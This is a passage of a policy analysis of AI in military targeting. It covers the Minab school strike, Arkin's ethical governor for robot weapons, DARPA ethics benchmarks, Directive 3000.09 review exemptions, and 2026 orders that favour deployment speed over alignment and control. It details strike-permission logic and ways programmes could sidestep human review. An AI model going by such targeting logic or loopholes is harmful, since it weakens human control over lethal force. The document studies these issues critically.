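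Three anonymous sources told CNN that senior officers had received warnings that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026). Two of them said that commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, according to the CNN text carried by Egypt Independent. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that the Pentagon had still not released its findings in mid-July, when lawmakers demanded them.

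If CNN's sources are right, Minab is the strongest case in this history of officers dropping a check because they thought it too slow. Buildings don't move, so by the delay formula an extra day of review would have lost almost no targets of this kind. The United States had set the deadline itself by choosing when to start the war. If comparing a database entry with a recent image took an analyst 15 minutes, checking all 1,000 of the first day's targets would have taken 250 hours, or one working day for 32 people. Doubtful cases would have taken longer, but commanders could have postponed those and attacked the rest.

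There was a good reason to move quickly against missiles and radars, since surprise matters most in the first hours and a launcher that survives them may fire. That reason does not apply to every building on an old base.

The role of AI is much less clear. Members of Congress asked Hegseth in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. No public finding settles either question. Army Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, who works with AI, argues in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) that old intelligence and the confusion of war were more likely to blame. He also writes that people validated the strike with satellite imagery. That is hard to reconcile with Just Security's account, unless the images were old or the reviewers checked only that the building was there and not whether its use had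 changed.

AI could have contributed even if it did not select the school as a target. Software that speeds up the rest of the process gives reviewers more targets to check in the same number of hours, and it can pass on outdated entries as quickly as accurate ones. Palantir's later update to Maven, which re-examines the intelligence behind a target, suggests that software could also have flagged the problem.

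Staff cuts are a similar case. The office that Hegseth had reduced existed to prevent this kind of accident, and more specialists might have noticed the fence or insisted on acting on the warnings. But the entry had been wrong for about ten years, through several administrations and the whole period when Austin's plan was in force, so the cuts can't have created the error. Only the full investigation could show whether they removed the person who would have caught it.

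Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the outdated data as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires. A commander who honestly believes that a check would take too long can argue that it was not feasible, so an exaggerated belief about delay can weaken a legal duty as well as a procedure. That argument is weak when the target is a fixed building and the attacker has already received a warning.

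### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026, while the Minab investigation was under way, the Pentagon approved but did not announce a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the guidance that staffs from all the services use to plan strikes. Bloomberg reported the contents on June 25, and Wondrasek summarises the report. The document foresees a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", partly to speed up operations. It also covers reducing civilian harm, warns against relying too much on AI output, and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas without offering ethical guidelines for them.

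Wondrasek concludes that the doctrine changes the commander's role from starting strikes to monitoring them. That may be right, but the quoted words don't prove it, because an "action" could mean releasing a weapon or ordering a drone to take another picture. Review would become supervision only if AI could start attacks. The Pentagon has not published the text, so outsiders can't tell which actions it covers. Doctrine also doesn't override Directive 3000.09, although the directive's senior review applies to weapons and not to software that only recommends targets.

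In the spring, Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to KTVZ. Legal experts told CNN for the same story that the law holds commanders responsible for their strikes but does not explicitly limit where in the kill chain they may use AI. Hegseth's statement is compatible with the new doctrine as long as a person still approves each attack.

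Five witnesses testified to members of Congress on September 16 at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). They came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university, and none represented the Pentagon. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission can't write legislation, so the hearing changed no rules.

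The warning identifies a loosening of review that is easy to miss. A commander with faster software can keep every step and signature but give each officer more targets to clear in a shift, without issuing the kind of orders that McChrystal's successors and Hegseth needed to change how review worked.

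## What became of the ethical governor for robot weapons?

In 2006 the US Army Research Office began funding a project that would have moved part of target review into the weapon. Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech wanted software that would keep an armed robot within the laws of war even when unsupervised. By 2009 his team had a prototype, the ethical governor, running in simulation. His final report to the Army mentions no plan to put it in a weapon.

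### How the software decides whether to fire

The ethical governor is named after the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep their speed within safe limits. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes it as a "bolt-on" software component that sits between the program that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. It examines only lethal actions. In the paper's tests, the rest of the software tried to attack every enemy it identified, and only the governor restrained it.

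The governor turns sensor readings, mission data and outside intelligence into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It then runs four checks in order.

1. The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty. People set the threshold before the mission, and a robot that falls short of it can move to get a better look.
2. The attack must not break any prohibition. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, a force's own orders about when it may fire.
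3. At least one obligation must apply. Obligations also come from the rules of engagement, and they name the targets that the mission requires the robot to attack.
4. The expected civilian harm must be acceptable for a target of that importance.

If any check fails, the weapon doesn't fire. The third check is stricter than the law, because it blocks attacks on lawful targets when no order covers them. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) defends this check as a way to assign responsibility, since a person must have written and accepted the order behind every attack.

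For the fourth check, the prototype rated each target's military importance from 1 to 5 and used these hypothetical limits:

| Importance of the target | Most civilian harm allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The software starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and checks each position from which the aircraft could release it. It discards any position that would break a prohibition, for example by damaging a hospital, and estimates the harm from each of the others. If the least harmful position is within the limit, the attack goes ahead from there. Otherwise the software tries the next most effective weapon, and it vetoes the attack if no weapon passes. At level 5 the limit on civilian harm rules out almost no attacks, so whoever sets the level has a large influence on how much harm the software permits.

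### Overrides and simulated guilt

An operator can immediately stop the robot from firing, without giving a reason. To make it fire against the governor's veto, two people, ideally the operator and a direct superior, must each enter a code. The operator must also read an explanation of every rule the shot would break and tick each one off. The system then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wiser to leave out the option to override a veto.

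The design combines the governor's decision and the operator's override with an "exclusive or", so an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Taken literally, this is dangerous. Suppose an operator overrides a permitted shot to stop it, and a moment later a bus arrives and the governor withdraws its permission. The override would now reverse a veto, and the weapon could fire. The two-code rule might prevent this, but separate controls for "stop" and "fire anyway" would avoid the problem.

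Before a mission, the operator works through a program called the responsibility advisor, which shows each obligation in plain language along with related cases from the news. The operator accepts the obligations one by one and types a name to take responsibility. These steps take time, but they happen before launch rather than while a target is in view.

The team also built an "ethical adaptor", which restricts the robot after something has gone wrong. It keeps a number that the researchers call guilt, though they don't suggest that the robot feels anything. The number rises when an attack kills friendly troops or civilians, or does more damage than the software predicted. As it rises, the adaptor switches off the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum, the robot can only do work such as reconnaissance until people have reviewed the mission. The same harm adds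 less guilt on a more important mission. In one simulated patrol, the aircraft bombed an enemy unit after predicting no civilian harm, and the number rose when ground forces reported two civilian deaths.

### A funeral and a convoy

One of the team's test scenarios is loosely based on an event from 2006, when the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. A simulated drone has orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside marked kill zones. It finds enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery in one of these zones, and its control software orders an attack.

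The governor records that the drone has identified the target and that the target is inside the zone and close to a cultural landmark. One prohibition covers any identified target near such a landmark, so the governor blocks the attack without running the later checks and reports the reason for a commander to see.

In a harder scenario, an enemy convoy is between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition rules out an attack altogether, and the drone's orders require it to engage convoys, so the governor searches for an acceptable way to attack. It selects a 500-pound guided bomb, released at a point that spares both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi.

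The search stops at the first weapon that passes, so it never compared this bomb with a smaller weapon. In the prototype's invented data, the bomb had a 90 percent chance of destroying a small convoy and endangered civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile had a 20 percent chance and endangered civilians within 20 feet. The drone carried four Hellfires. If their chances were independent, firing all four would have had a 59 percent chance of success and might have spared the taxi. A commander could reasonably prefer either attack, but the software would have offered only the bomb.

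These tests showed that the program applied its rules as written when it had the right facts. They did not show whether a drone could gather those facts, because the simulation supplied them. The team also did not compare the governor with human crews facing the same situations. The responsibility advisor was tested even more lightly: an experimenter played an inexperienced user and confirmed that the right warnings appeared.

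### What the veto would cost in combat

The team wanted the governor to work in real time but didn't report how long the calculations took in its accounts of the scenarios. Suppose the software checks 1,000 release positions for each of four weapons and spends a thousandth of a second on each position. A full search would take four seconds. If targets stay exposed for an average of one minute, the delay formula used earlier for human approval gives a loss of about 6 percent of them. Waiting thirty seconds for legal advice would lose 39 percent. A robot with the governor is therefore slower than one that fires freely, but could be faster than one that waits for a lawyer.

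Mistaken vetoes of lawful attacks could matter more than computing time. The weapon fires only when every check succeeds, so small error rates add up. If each of the four checks correctly passes 95 percent of lawful targets, and the errors are independent, the software will permit only 81 percent of lawful attacks.

The rules, rather than faulty sensors, would cause some of these losses. The team's cemetery rule has no exception for fighters shooting from among the graves, although protected sites can lose their protection when an enemy uses them to fight. It also covers targets only near a landmark. A programmer could add exceptions, but each would require the sensors to recognise more, such as where the shots came from.

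The largest penalty probably comes from telling fighters and civilians apart. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 100 are fighters. With a lenient threshold, the software identifies 90 of the fighters but also mislabels 5 percent of the civilians, or 45 people, as fighters. A third of the people it would treat as targets are civilians. A stricter threshold might cut the mislabeled share to 1 percent of civilians, or nine people, but identify only 60 fighters. The force would lose 30 more lawful targets, and about one in eight people labeled as fighters would still be a civilian.

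No later check reliably catches these mistakes. Once the software labels a civilian as a fighter, the prohibitions on attacking civilians no longer seem to apply. A governor that relied on the outdated entry for the school in Minab would not have identified it as a school, so it would not have applied the rules that protect schools.

### The argument with the critics

Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, doubted that any such system could work. Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009) reports that he began seeking press coverage because armed forces were using unmanned vehicles to kill as well as to watch. He told experts in London that a robot able to tell friend from foe was at least 50 years away, according to TechRadar's *Robotics Prof issues warning on military bots*. In 2012 Sharkey wrote that a robot's sensors might detect a human "but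 they could not tell us much else", such as whether a soldier was wounded or trying to surrender.

Arkin and colleagues conceded much of this, writing that accurate target identification was beyond the state of the art in most situations and that their work assumed somebody would solve the problem. They expected machines to outperform people eventually, because machines can process data faster, use more kinds of sensors and combine views from many places at once.

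Sharkey's objection has weakened for some targets. Guidance modules in Ukraine already follow vehicles by camera, and a tank in an open field is fairly easy to recognise. The objection remains strong for people, whose status can depend on a gesture or on what they were doing ten minutes earlier. Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott later proposed a more modest "minimally just" AI, which would veto only attacks on clearly protected people and objects.

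Arkin's main defence is that robots could eventually behave more humanely than soldiers. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car because waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait because its destruction would cost only money, and Arkin and colleagues argue that an ethical robot must value civilian lives above its own survival. This is a good argument for restraint, and it holds even if the robot's sensors are worse than human eyes. But it applies equally to a remote-controlled robot, whose operator is also out of danger. A robot that waits will also sometimes lose a lawful target or be destroyed, so waiting carries its own performance penalty.

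Another objection is that the governor does harm even if it never works. Fleischman, in *Just say "no!" to lethal autonomous robotic weapons*, calls it an "ethical smoke-screen" that makes research on such weapons look legitimate. Arkin answers, in effect, that armies will build autonomous weapons anyway, so somebody should work on restraining them. If the assumption of lawful behaviour in his survey with Moshkina made people more accepting of armed robots, a governor that exists only in simulation could win support for weapons that don't have one. To show this had happened, a critic would need to find officials citing the governor when they approved or bought a weapon.

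In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) asks who is responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in an atrocity, a problem that better sensors cannot solve. If the machine makes its own choices, he thinks it would be unjust to blame the commander, who did not control them. But it is unjust to the victims if nobody answers for the deaths.

Arkin's reply is the responsibility advisor. Somebody writes each rule, somebody accepts it before the mission, and the ethical rules can't change while the robot is in the field, so investigators can trace a killing back to a person. This works well when the rule was bad, but less well when the rule was sound and the camera system misclassified a shovel as a rifle. By typing a name before launch, the operator accepted responsibility for an error that nobody could have predicted from reading the rules. Modern image recognition makes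 responsibility harder to trace, because engineers can't inspect a neural network the way they can read a written prohibition.

In a later article, *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow accepts that the case for autonomous targeting is stronger in some restricted settings than critics have acknowledged. He still favours a ban because he thinks leaving killing to a machine fails to respect the humanity of the people killed. He admits that this depends partly on whether we see the robot as the killer or only as a soldier's tool. For someone who shares his view, evidence that a governor was fast, cheap and accurate would not make the weapon acceptable.

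### What the Army did with it

The project was small: in its last reporting period it paid for the equivalent of about two full-time people, mostly graduate students. In the final report, Arkin lists 26 talks about the work, including briefings to an Army Science Board study of armed ground robots and a Defense Department workshop on autonomy, so senior military audiences had heard of the idea. The report doesn't record how they responded, and neither it nor the team's later papers describe the Army rejecting the governor because it was too slow or too expensive.

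This makes the governor a poor example of a constraint that failed because of its perceived performance penalty, though a military audience may have worried about the penalty without publishing those concerns. Two simpler explanations fit the available facts.

One possible explanation for why the ethical governor wasn't adopted is that its design wasn't ready. *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008) quotes the conclusion of Arkin's first long report, which calls its steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". By 2009 the team had working software, but it used invented weapon data and relied on sensors that were only assumed to exist, so an Army programme manager could not have bought it and installed it on a robot.

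The other reason is that the Army had no robot that needed an ethical governor. Soldiers fired its SWORDS robots by remote control. A 2007 Army solicitation that Arkin cited left the final decision to attack with a human operator and asked designers only to consider fully autonomous engagement as well. Sparrow's 2007 article describes a much larger Army project, Future Combat Systems, which was meant to produce a "robot army" by 2012, but the Pentagon cancelled it in 2009. Directive 3000.09, issued three years later, did not require software that could veto an attack.

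The lack of a requirement seems the stronger explanation, because armies routinely pay to develop immature technology that they want. The Army funded a prototype for three years, and a programme that needed the governor could have paid for the next stage. The perceived penalty may still have contributed indirectly, if officials left a veto out of their requirements because they expected it to interfere. This is a guess that planning documents from those years could confirm.

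### Ethical control without a moral robot

At the Naval Postgraduate School in California, Don Brutzman and colleagues tried to get a similar result with less ambitious software. In a 2018 article on maritime robots, they proposed that people define a mission so precisely that the robot only has to follow it, much as a ship's crew follows orders. They rejected the idea that a robot needs its own moral reasoning.

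The mission is a series of goals, such as "search this area" or "track that boat". Each goal ends in success, failure or an exception. An exception means that the robot can't continue without breaking a limit. The orders specify what the robot does after each outcome, which can include waiting for a person's permission. Before launch, other software checks the orders for contradictions. The same method can govern missions without weapons, as in one of the group's scenarios, where an unmanned craft helps find a sailor who has fallen overboard.

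With this structure, a computer can quickly test every path through a mission, because ten goals with three possible outcomes each give at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths. Arkin's governor has to evaluate whatever situation its sensors detect, so nobody could test every case in advance.

Most of the performance penalty comes before launch, when people write and test the orders. In the field, the main loss is flexibility, because a robot that meets something its orders don't cover must stop or call for help. That might be tolerable for a patrol boat with hours to spare but might be a serious handicap for a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed. The tests also share a weakness with Arkin's, because a robot that has tracked the wrong boat can follow a path that is correct at every step and still make the wrong attack.

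### DARPA tries to measure ethics

The US military's research agency, DARPA, has since turned from building ethical robots to testing them. Its Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values programme, or ASIMOV, began with a call for proposals in January 2024. That December, DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, among them Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales. One contract, with CoVar, was worth $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing*.

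ASIMOV's contractors work on benchmarks that rate how ethically difficult a situation is and how well a given machine handles it. The programme does not develop weapons or the software that controls them. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

The programme's present state is unclear. Keller describes it in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* as a 24-month effort in two phases. Contracts from late 2024 would have run out in late 2026 unless DARPA extended them. DARPA's programme page, *ASIMOV*, gives no end date or results, and the agency does not appear to have announced a conclusion or a renewal.

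*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) probably belongs to the ASIMOV programme, though the paper doesn't mention it. It presents a test system developed with DARPA money by a team that includes Kitware. The system breaks five broad principles, such as reliability, into 135 things that a simulation can record, such as whether a drone recognised a particular vehicle. Each gets a difficulty from 0 to 100, based on conditions like fog, rain and altitude. A test is rated only as difficult as its easiest condition, so a flight in thick fog but no rain counts as easy. This keeps a developer from claiming too much based on one hard condition.

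The method for combining results is odder. A machine's score in a run is the difficulty of the easiest test it *passed*, and a separate confidence figure gives the share of tests it passed. The researchers' own worked example has three tests:

| Run | Difficulty 30 | Difficulty 50 | Difficulty 80 | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 30 | 100% |
| 2 | Fail | Pass | Pass | 50 | 67% |

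The machine did worse in the second run, but its score rose from 30 to 50. The lower confidence figure reflects the failure, but a buyer who looked only at the score would prefer the second run.

Diller and colleagues tested the system on a simulated quadcopter that searches for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and marks it as a target. They generated 215 versions of the mission. The drone classified enemies, bystanders and other objects well and usually completed its task. But it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in easy conditions, and the researchers concluded that nobody should use it where civilians are likely to be present. The drone could recognise civilians but did not take account of them, which is the problem a governor is meant to solve.

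The same setup could provide the measurement that Arkin's project never made. A tester could rerun the 215 missions with a rule that blocks marking near bystanders and count how many the drone still completes. The published results cover only the drone without such a rule.

### How much should civilian harm weigh?

Speed has also shaped research on how to test autonomous weapons. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) argue that having people judge every ethical choice in a very large set of simulations would make the exercise too slow. They propose that people define the ethical measures beforehand, software decide how much each measure counts, and people then choose among the best options. All three work at the University of New South Wales, which shares an ASIMOV contract with Arizona State University, according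 to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). Their paper acknowledges Defense Department funding but doesn't name the programme.

Their example uses invented data to decide which of two settings is better suited to an autonomous weapon. The first setting scores 15 for protecting friendly forces and 4 for proportionality, which represents how ethically acceptable the use of force is. The second scores 8 and 10. The overall score is a weighted average, so the answer depends on the weights. The researchers compare three ways to calculate them.

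| Basis for the weights | Weight on proportionality | Preferred setting |
|---|---|---|
| How the variation in results is spread across settings | 0.46 | First |
| How far that spread differs from an expert's estimate | 0.93 | Second |
| How informative each measure is compared with the other | 0.50 | First |

The preference changes when the weight on proportionality passes 7/13, or about 0.54. Akay and colleagues take the disagreement as a reason to include human judgment, which only the second method does. But that method gives a measure more weight the further the simulation result is from the expert's estimate. The 0.93 weight on proportionality therefore reflects the expert's error in estimating it, not a belief that it matters most. If the expert had predicted the spread exactly, proportionality would have received a weight of zero. The third method is also flawed because, with only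 two measures, its formula gives them equal weight whatever the data.

The researchers suggest that an autonomous weapon could also use these methods in the field to decide whether to fire. That would depart greatly from Arkin's design, in which no military gain can justify breaking a prohibition. In a weighted average, a big enough gain can outweigh any harm. The general approach also treats a measure that hardly varies as uninformative, so the researchers say that casualties would count for less in the decision if they were high in every simulated situation.

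## How do procurement rules weigh constraints against speed?

The ethical governor stayed in simulation mainly because no requirement called for one. Officials set many of a weapon's limits long before anyone fires it, when they decide what the supplier must deliver, which tests the weapon must pass and who can stop the programme.

### How a safeguard gets into a contract

Suppose an army wants an attack drone that can't strike outside an area its commander has marked. The army can put this in the requirements, so that every bidder designs for it from the start and bears the extra cost. It can also set a test, such as requiring the drone to break off its attack in at least 495 of 500 flights with false position signals. Without a test, a supplier can claim to meet the requirement with a feature that fails in the field.

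Alternatively, the buyer can leave the design open and have senior officials review the drone later. Suppliers get more freedom, but they have to guess what will satisfy the reviewers, who may reject the drone after the suppliers have spent most of the money.

A safeguard that no requirement, test or review covers earns no credit, but it still competes with features that do. In this invented example, two drones differ only in that one has a boundary system, which adds $200 to its price and shortens its range by a kilometre. The buyer gives full points to the best offer on each measure and proportionally fewer to the other.

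| Measure | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Range (40 points) | 20 km: 40 | 19 km: 38 |
| Speed (30 points) | 100 km/h: 30 | 100 km/h: 30 |
| Price (30 points) | $2,000: 30 | $2,200: 27.3 |
| Total | 100 | 95.3 |

The drone with the safeguard loses, even if the buyer would gladly have paid $200 for the safeguard. If the buyer reserved 5 of the 100 points for the safeguard and scaled the other criteria down to 95, that drone would win by 95.5 to 95. A safeguard can disappear this way because the buyer left it off the score sheet, even if nobody overestimates its performance penalty.

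### Which American weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), combines design requirements, tests and a senior review. Autonomous weapons must pass the senior review unless they qualify for an exemption. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

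At each stage, the officials must verify seven things, including that commanders can exercise appropriate judgment, that the design limits the consequences of failures, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Before fielding, they must also see proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Fast reprogramming would also help an army respond to a new enemy jammer, so this safeguard may improve performance.

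Early experiments don't need approval. Horowitz, then responsible for the policy at the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the directive doesn't cover the science and technology phase, where the most advanced autonomous projects still were. But the Department of Defense defines fielding as any operational use, including use of a prototype, so a service can't avoid the second review by classifying a drone's use in combat as an experiment.

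The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review. The examples here are illustrative.

| Exempt weapon | Example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no intended autonomous mode | A missile that homes in on a tank an operator chose |
| Operator-supervised, defending bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or mass attack by engaging equipment | A ship's gun that shoots down missiles |
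| Operator-supervised, defending deployed uncrewed vehicles by engaging equipment | A robot boat that shoots down attack drones |
| Non-lethal and non-kinetic, used against equipment | A jammer that disables drones |

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "defending" could cover almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory. A supply robot that strayed near enemy tanks could fire at them without senior approval. The rule allows it to attack only equipment, but tanks usually have people inside.

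The 2023 text also exempts networked defences with a remote supervisor. Breaking Defense interprets this as letting such a weapon keep firing after its network fails. That interpretation is debatable, because the exemption covers only weapons that an operator can stop before they do unacceptable damage, and an operator who has lost the connection can't stop them.

The semi-autonomous exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. A drone with software that can choose targets is exempt from the review if the service intends an operator to choose them every time. Commanders need approval to use it any other way.

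The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", a term the directive doesn't define. The waiver doesn't cancel the separate requirements for testing and legal review. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

### Does the review slow programmes down?

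In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. But when campaigners asked in January 2023 how often it had used the process, the Pentagon said it couldn't comment on specific weapons.

The public record has improved little since then. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. In June, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive. No public source appears to name a weapon that has passed or failed the review. Members of Congress may know more, because a 2024 law requires annual reports to the defence committees through 2029 on the approval and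 deployment of such weapons.

The absence of reviews up to 2019 is hard to interpret. Perhaps no service had an autonomous weapon ready for formal development, or every candidate was exempt or had a waiver. Programme managers might also have kept an operator in charge of choosing targets to avoid the review. If so, the review requirement affected which weapons the military developed, even though officials never had to make a decision. Internal design documents could show whether this happened.

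The review's reputation would give a manager reason to avoid it. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, called the review "incredibly rigorous". The article also noted that Pentagon policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons or mention a "human in the loop", so some of the perceived penalty may have come from a mistaken belief that the weapons were banned.

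Others argue that the process helps developers. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a longtime advocate of military drones, told Breaking Defense that the 2012 text required a review without explaining how to get one. The revision added a flowchart and a working group that can tell a programme whether it needs approval. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought this gave project managers "a green light". Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, complained that the directive facilitates the development of autonomous weapons. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, found that the update clarified the policy without substantially changing it.

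People who disagree about whether autonomous weapons should exist agreed that clearer rules would make them easier to develop. Their agreement is fairly good evidence about the 2023 changes, but it is a forecast, and it doesn't show that a programme with a clear review moves faster than one with no review.

Clear instructions can shorten the time a manager spends finding out what to submit, but they don't speed up the officials' decision, for which the directive sets no deadline. The Pentagon hasn't published how long either step takes. If preparation took a year and the decision three months, better instructions could remove most of the delay without removing the check.

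### Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026

On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy in which Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment usually means how reliably a system pursues what its developers or users intend. The strategy doesn't define the term or estimate either risk.

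Hegseth's judgment is reasonable for some purposes. If a new model drafts supply requests badly, a clerk can correct them, and waiting a year for a better-tested model wastes the clerk's time. But a mistake in a targeting system can kill people before anyone corrects it. The strategy calls for speed in both settings. One of its seven lead projects gives office software to the whole department, and another develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

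The strategy also changes what suppliers compete on. It directs the department's chief AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach troops within 30 days of public release and makes this a "primary procurement criterion". It also calls for a benchmark for "model objectivity" to become a primary criterion. It doesn't make reliability or an operator's ability to stop the system a primary criterion.

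Suppose a supplier releases a better model every 90 days. If checking and installing each one takes 30 days, troops have the newest model for 60 days out of 90 and its predecessor for the other 30. If the work takes 60 days, they use the older model for an additional third of the time. The lost performance would matter a great deal if the new model could do something essential that the old one couldn't, but very little if it was only slightly better. The 30-day criterion treats both cases alike, and it penalises a supplier who needs the extra month to find dangerous faults.

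Hegseth also ordered measures of "deployment velocity" for the lead projects, with monthly reports to the deputy secretary. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its "mission impact". A safeguard that makes operators pause could reduce use and therefore funding, unless avoided mistakes count toward mission impact. The strategy leaves the AI office to define that measure.

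Hegseth gave the under secretary for research and engineering a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. The strategy lists testing, certification and contracting among the "blockers." The under secretary, whose job now includes removing obstacles, is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development.

Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board could in principle waive parts of it. However, the directive lets only the deputy secretary waive its senior review, and the strategy doesn't mention the directive. No waiver of the review by the board has become public. If the board did waive it, officials might argue that they had not acted "under" the directive and so didn't need to notify Congress.

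The strategy could also weaken the directive without changing its text. The directive requires weapons that use AI to follow the department's responsible AI strategy, and Hegseth ordered the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memo. A change to that guidance could alter what reviewers check. Hegseth also ordered that contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use", the demand at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

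The strategy is the clearest case so far of a perceived penalty becoming a purchasing rule. Hegseth assumed that caution does more harm than it prevents, and buyers must now act on that assumption whether or not it is true of the system they are buying.

### A presidential order for speed and control

Five months later, on June 5, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells the national security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid AI deployment. It also requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

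The memorandum defines a system as controllable if people can monitor its operation and correct it as needed, and as steerable if they can shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives. Steerability is close to what researchers mean by alignment, and Hegseth had been willing to accept imperfect alignment. The two documents are compatible if "steerable" allows for some failures, but neither specifies how many.

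"Controllable" is also open to interpretation. A drone that an operator can recall within two seconds satisfies the definition, and a swarm might too if engineers correct its software after a bad mission. A buyer could turn the word into a requirement by specifying who must be able to stop the weapon, how quickly, and whether they must be able to do so under jamming. Without such details, a contractor can promise a controllable weapon while offering almost any degree of human involvement.

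In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz draw on their experience as former officials to assess the order. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks it requires both speed and safeguards. Horowitz thinks it continues more of the Biden administration's policy than the White House admits, but doubts that people will trust this administration to carry out the safeguards.

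Agencies have a stronger incentive to deliver models quickly than to ensure that people can control them, because anyone can see whether a model arrived within 30 days, while checking control takes tests. The White House ordered standard testing methods within 120 days and plans for an AI test range. If these work as intended, they could give buyers evidence about control that is as easy to compare as a delivery date.

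### The rewrite of Directive 3000.09

Trump's memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published the update, and the public version is still the one from January 2023. People outside the government therefore can't tell whether the update keeps the senior review, shortens it or changes which weapons need it.

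The Pentagon could have finished a new version without publishing it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law requires it to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. If officials met the September deadline, the committees should have known by early October.

The Pentagon must now review the directive every year. CSIS welcomes this as the first fixed revision cycle, though Horowitz said in 2023 that the department already had to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. CSIS thinks the revision will matter only if it updates the definition of an autonomous weapon system, because people still associate the term with drones and missiles while the important decisions increasingly happen in software.

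Annual revision has a drawback for developers, because a weapon that takes three years to get from its first senior approval to its second could face three sets of rule changes. If the new rules moved the line between exempt and reviewed weapons, a team might have to redesign something that officials had already approved. Republican Senator Mike Rounds argued for frequent updates, telling NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months.

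Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, objected to the 90-day schedule in a letter to Hegseth, arguing that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that an ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. He asked whether the Pentagon had studied this danger, what would prevent friendly fire, and whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory.

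This is a military argument for keeping the constraint. If a weapon saves a minute per strike but the Air Force loses its nearest runway as a result, the force performs worse. Gallego didn't estimate how likely that is, and he was criticising a revision he hadn't seen. He also made a moral argument to NOTUS, that removing people from the kill chain makes it easier to kill and so to go to war. He had asked Hegseth to reply by June 26 and had not heard back when NOTUS spoke to him, about a week after he sent the letter.

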